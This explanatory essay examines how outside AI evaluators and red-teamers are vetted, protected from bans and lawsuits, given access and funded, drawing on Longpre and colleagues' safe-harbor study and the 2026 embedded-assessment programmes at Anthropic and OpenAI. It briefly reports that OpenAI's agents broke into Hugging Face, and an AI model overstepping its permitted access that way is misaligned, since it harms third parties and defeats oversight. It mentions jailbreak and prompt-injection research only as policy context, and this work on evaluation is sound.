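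Testers who take no money from a developer may still need an account with it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues examined the policies of seven AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Leading companies' terms prohibited many of the methods that researchers use to find flaws, including jailbreaks, and allowed the companies to suspend accounts without explanation or appeal. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator produced plagiarised images.

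Fear of a ban, like a payment rule, can affect what people test. Longpre and colleagues warn that researchers might choose milder attacks, or test text instead of more provocative images. Most of the research they knew of focused on models from Meta, whose Llama models people could download and attack on their own computers, and OpenAI, which often enforced its rules loosely. A company with stricter enforcement may therefore receive less outside scrutiny, even if its models are no safer.

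This evidence came from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do such work, so it leaves out people who were too worried to begin. It gives plausible reasons why bans discourage testing but can't show how often that happens.

In the United States, a company might also sue a tester under laws against unauthorised computer access or against bypassing technical protections for copyrighted work. Some companies had promised legal protection, mostly for research into traditional security flaws. But Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so they could withdraw the protection if a finding embarrassed them.

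Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Those rules would usually let a researcher publish a flaw after an agreed delay, often 90 days. Universities or other independent bodies could decide who gets access, and banned researchers could appeal through a transparent process. But a company can't promise protection from criminal charges. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research, but that policy may not cover research on other harms, such as hate speech.

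Some terms have become more permissive since the survey. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic now run safety bounties, but testers who study harms those bounties exclude can't assume the same protection applies.

### The case for confidentiality and vetting

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings private. If a tester publishes a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon, others can use it until the developer blocks it. The model's answers may remain dangerous after that. Developers also have reason to vet testers, because a malicious person could join a bounty and keep the best attack for himself. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty in protecting researchers from account bans is telling them apart from malicious users.

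The arguments for secrecy are stronger for a tester's methods than for her results. She could report that 3 of her 20 attempts produced usable instructions without publishing the prompts or the answers. For a harm such as bad legal advice, even the full conversation would be of little use to an attacker, so a blanket nondisclosure agreement is harder to justify.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that information a company regards as valuable intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risks, which has led to disputes over redactions. An evaluator can't always explain a risk fully without revealing something that would help a competitor.

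A developer that vets outside researchers can favour people it knows. Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that researchers with contacts at OpenAI found it easier to get into the company's access programmes. If a university or government body did the vetting, it could exclude dangerous applicants without letting developers choose their critics.

### Who pays the embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Later that month, both companies joined Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA in a voluntary White House accord. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

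These commitments did not settle who would pay. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) listed funding among the unanswered questions. Anthropic also acknowledged that there was no agreed standard for funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, while nonprofit evaluators would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture also have a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has said that evaluators should be independent. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* lists two examples of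 this independence, owning no shares in the developer and receiving no funding from it, and Accenture would not meet the second.

METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. It does accept free access to models. An evaluator that refuses payment can still lose its access by publishing bad news.

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators.

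| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third, including METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

At the upper two levels, evaluators can publicly challenge redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. At the first level, they need Anthropic's approval, which gives the company much more control. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review, so SecureBio may have a reason to avoid a dispute even if no fee is involved.

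Evaluators can at least tell readers what they could not check. METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR explained that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### OpenAI's narrower access

In November, OpenAI named four AI research organisations as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR has a policy of refusing payment, but this does not show how the other three will cover their costs, and press coverage has focused on what OpenAI will let them see.

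Critics say the access falls short of Altman's promise. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

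Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve or reject individual members of an assessor's team. This resembles the old system in Gujarat, where factories chose their auditors.

Apollo's terms for publication, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, provide some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

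Those rights are useful only if employees are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more cautious. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would reduce this problem.

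Goodfire's role raises a different conflict. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will help debug OpenAI's training runs, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Its help could make the models safer, but Goodfire will be assessing training that it helped improve.

Short visits can limit an assessment even when the assessors are financially independent. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Mother Jones, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the many records. The researchers acknowledged that those agents had much worse judgement than people.

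### Other sources of money

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on one AI company, and that the hope of a job there could also influence them. They compare the danger to the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for Enron and overlooked signs of fraud.

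Germany's technical inspection associations began after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. An inspector that also insures what it inspects has a strong reason to find faults, because it may have to pay for damage from any it misses. A testing contractor usually has no such reason unless its contract makes it liable.

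Several kinds of funding for AI testing were in use in 2026. Each left the tester dependent on someone.

| Source of money | Example | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | Anthropic pays Accenture | Future business and access |
| Several developers | Four developers sponsored Gray Swan's October contest | Sponsors' choices about models and access |
| Government | The UK AI Security Institute tests models and sponsors contests | Political support and developers' cooperation |
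| Donations | METR relies on donors | Donors' priorities and developers' cooperation |

Joint sponsorship makes it harder for one company to end a contest over an embarrassing result, but the sponsors may share an interest in excluding some subjects. In Gray Swan's first prompt injection contest, developers helped design the scenarios, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Their knowledge may have improved the tests, but their involvement also gave the companies influence over them.

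Government institutes can check the sponsors. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received the full data from that contest, while each developer received only part of it, so the institutes could compare companies and test their claims. But the institutes also face political pressure. CNBC reports that President Trump did not want to slow the AI industry's growth, which could make a US institute reluctant to publish a damaging result.

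Donations can pay for work that neither a company nor a government wants, but donors may lose interest or have ties to the industry. Evaluators may also struggle to raise enough money to test every important model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model.

Developers could still provide the money without choosing who receives it. They could pay into a common fund, and an independent body would assign assessors, pay them from the fund and repeat some of their tests. This would be close to the Gujarat system, although the researchers there raised the money themselves rather than charging the factories. Anthropic and OpenAI now choose their own assessors and would have to give up that power.
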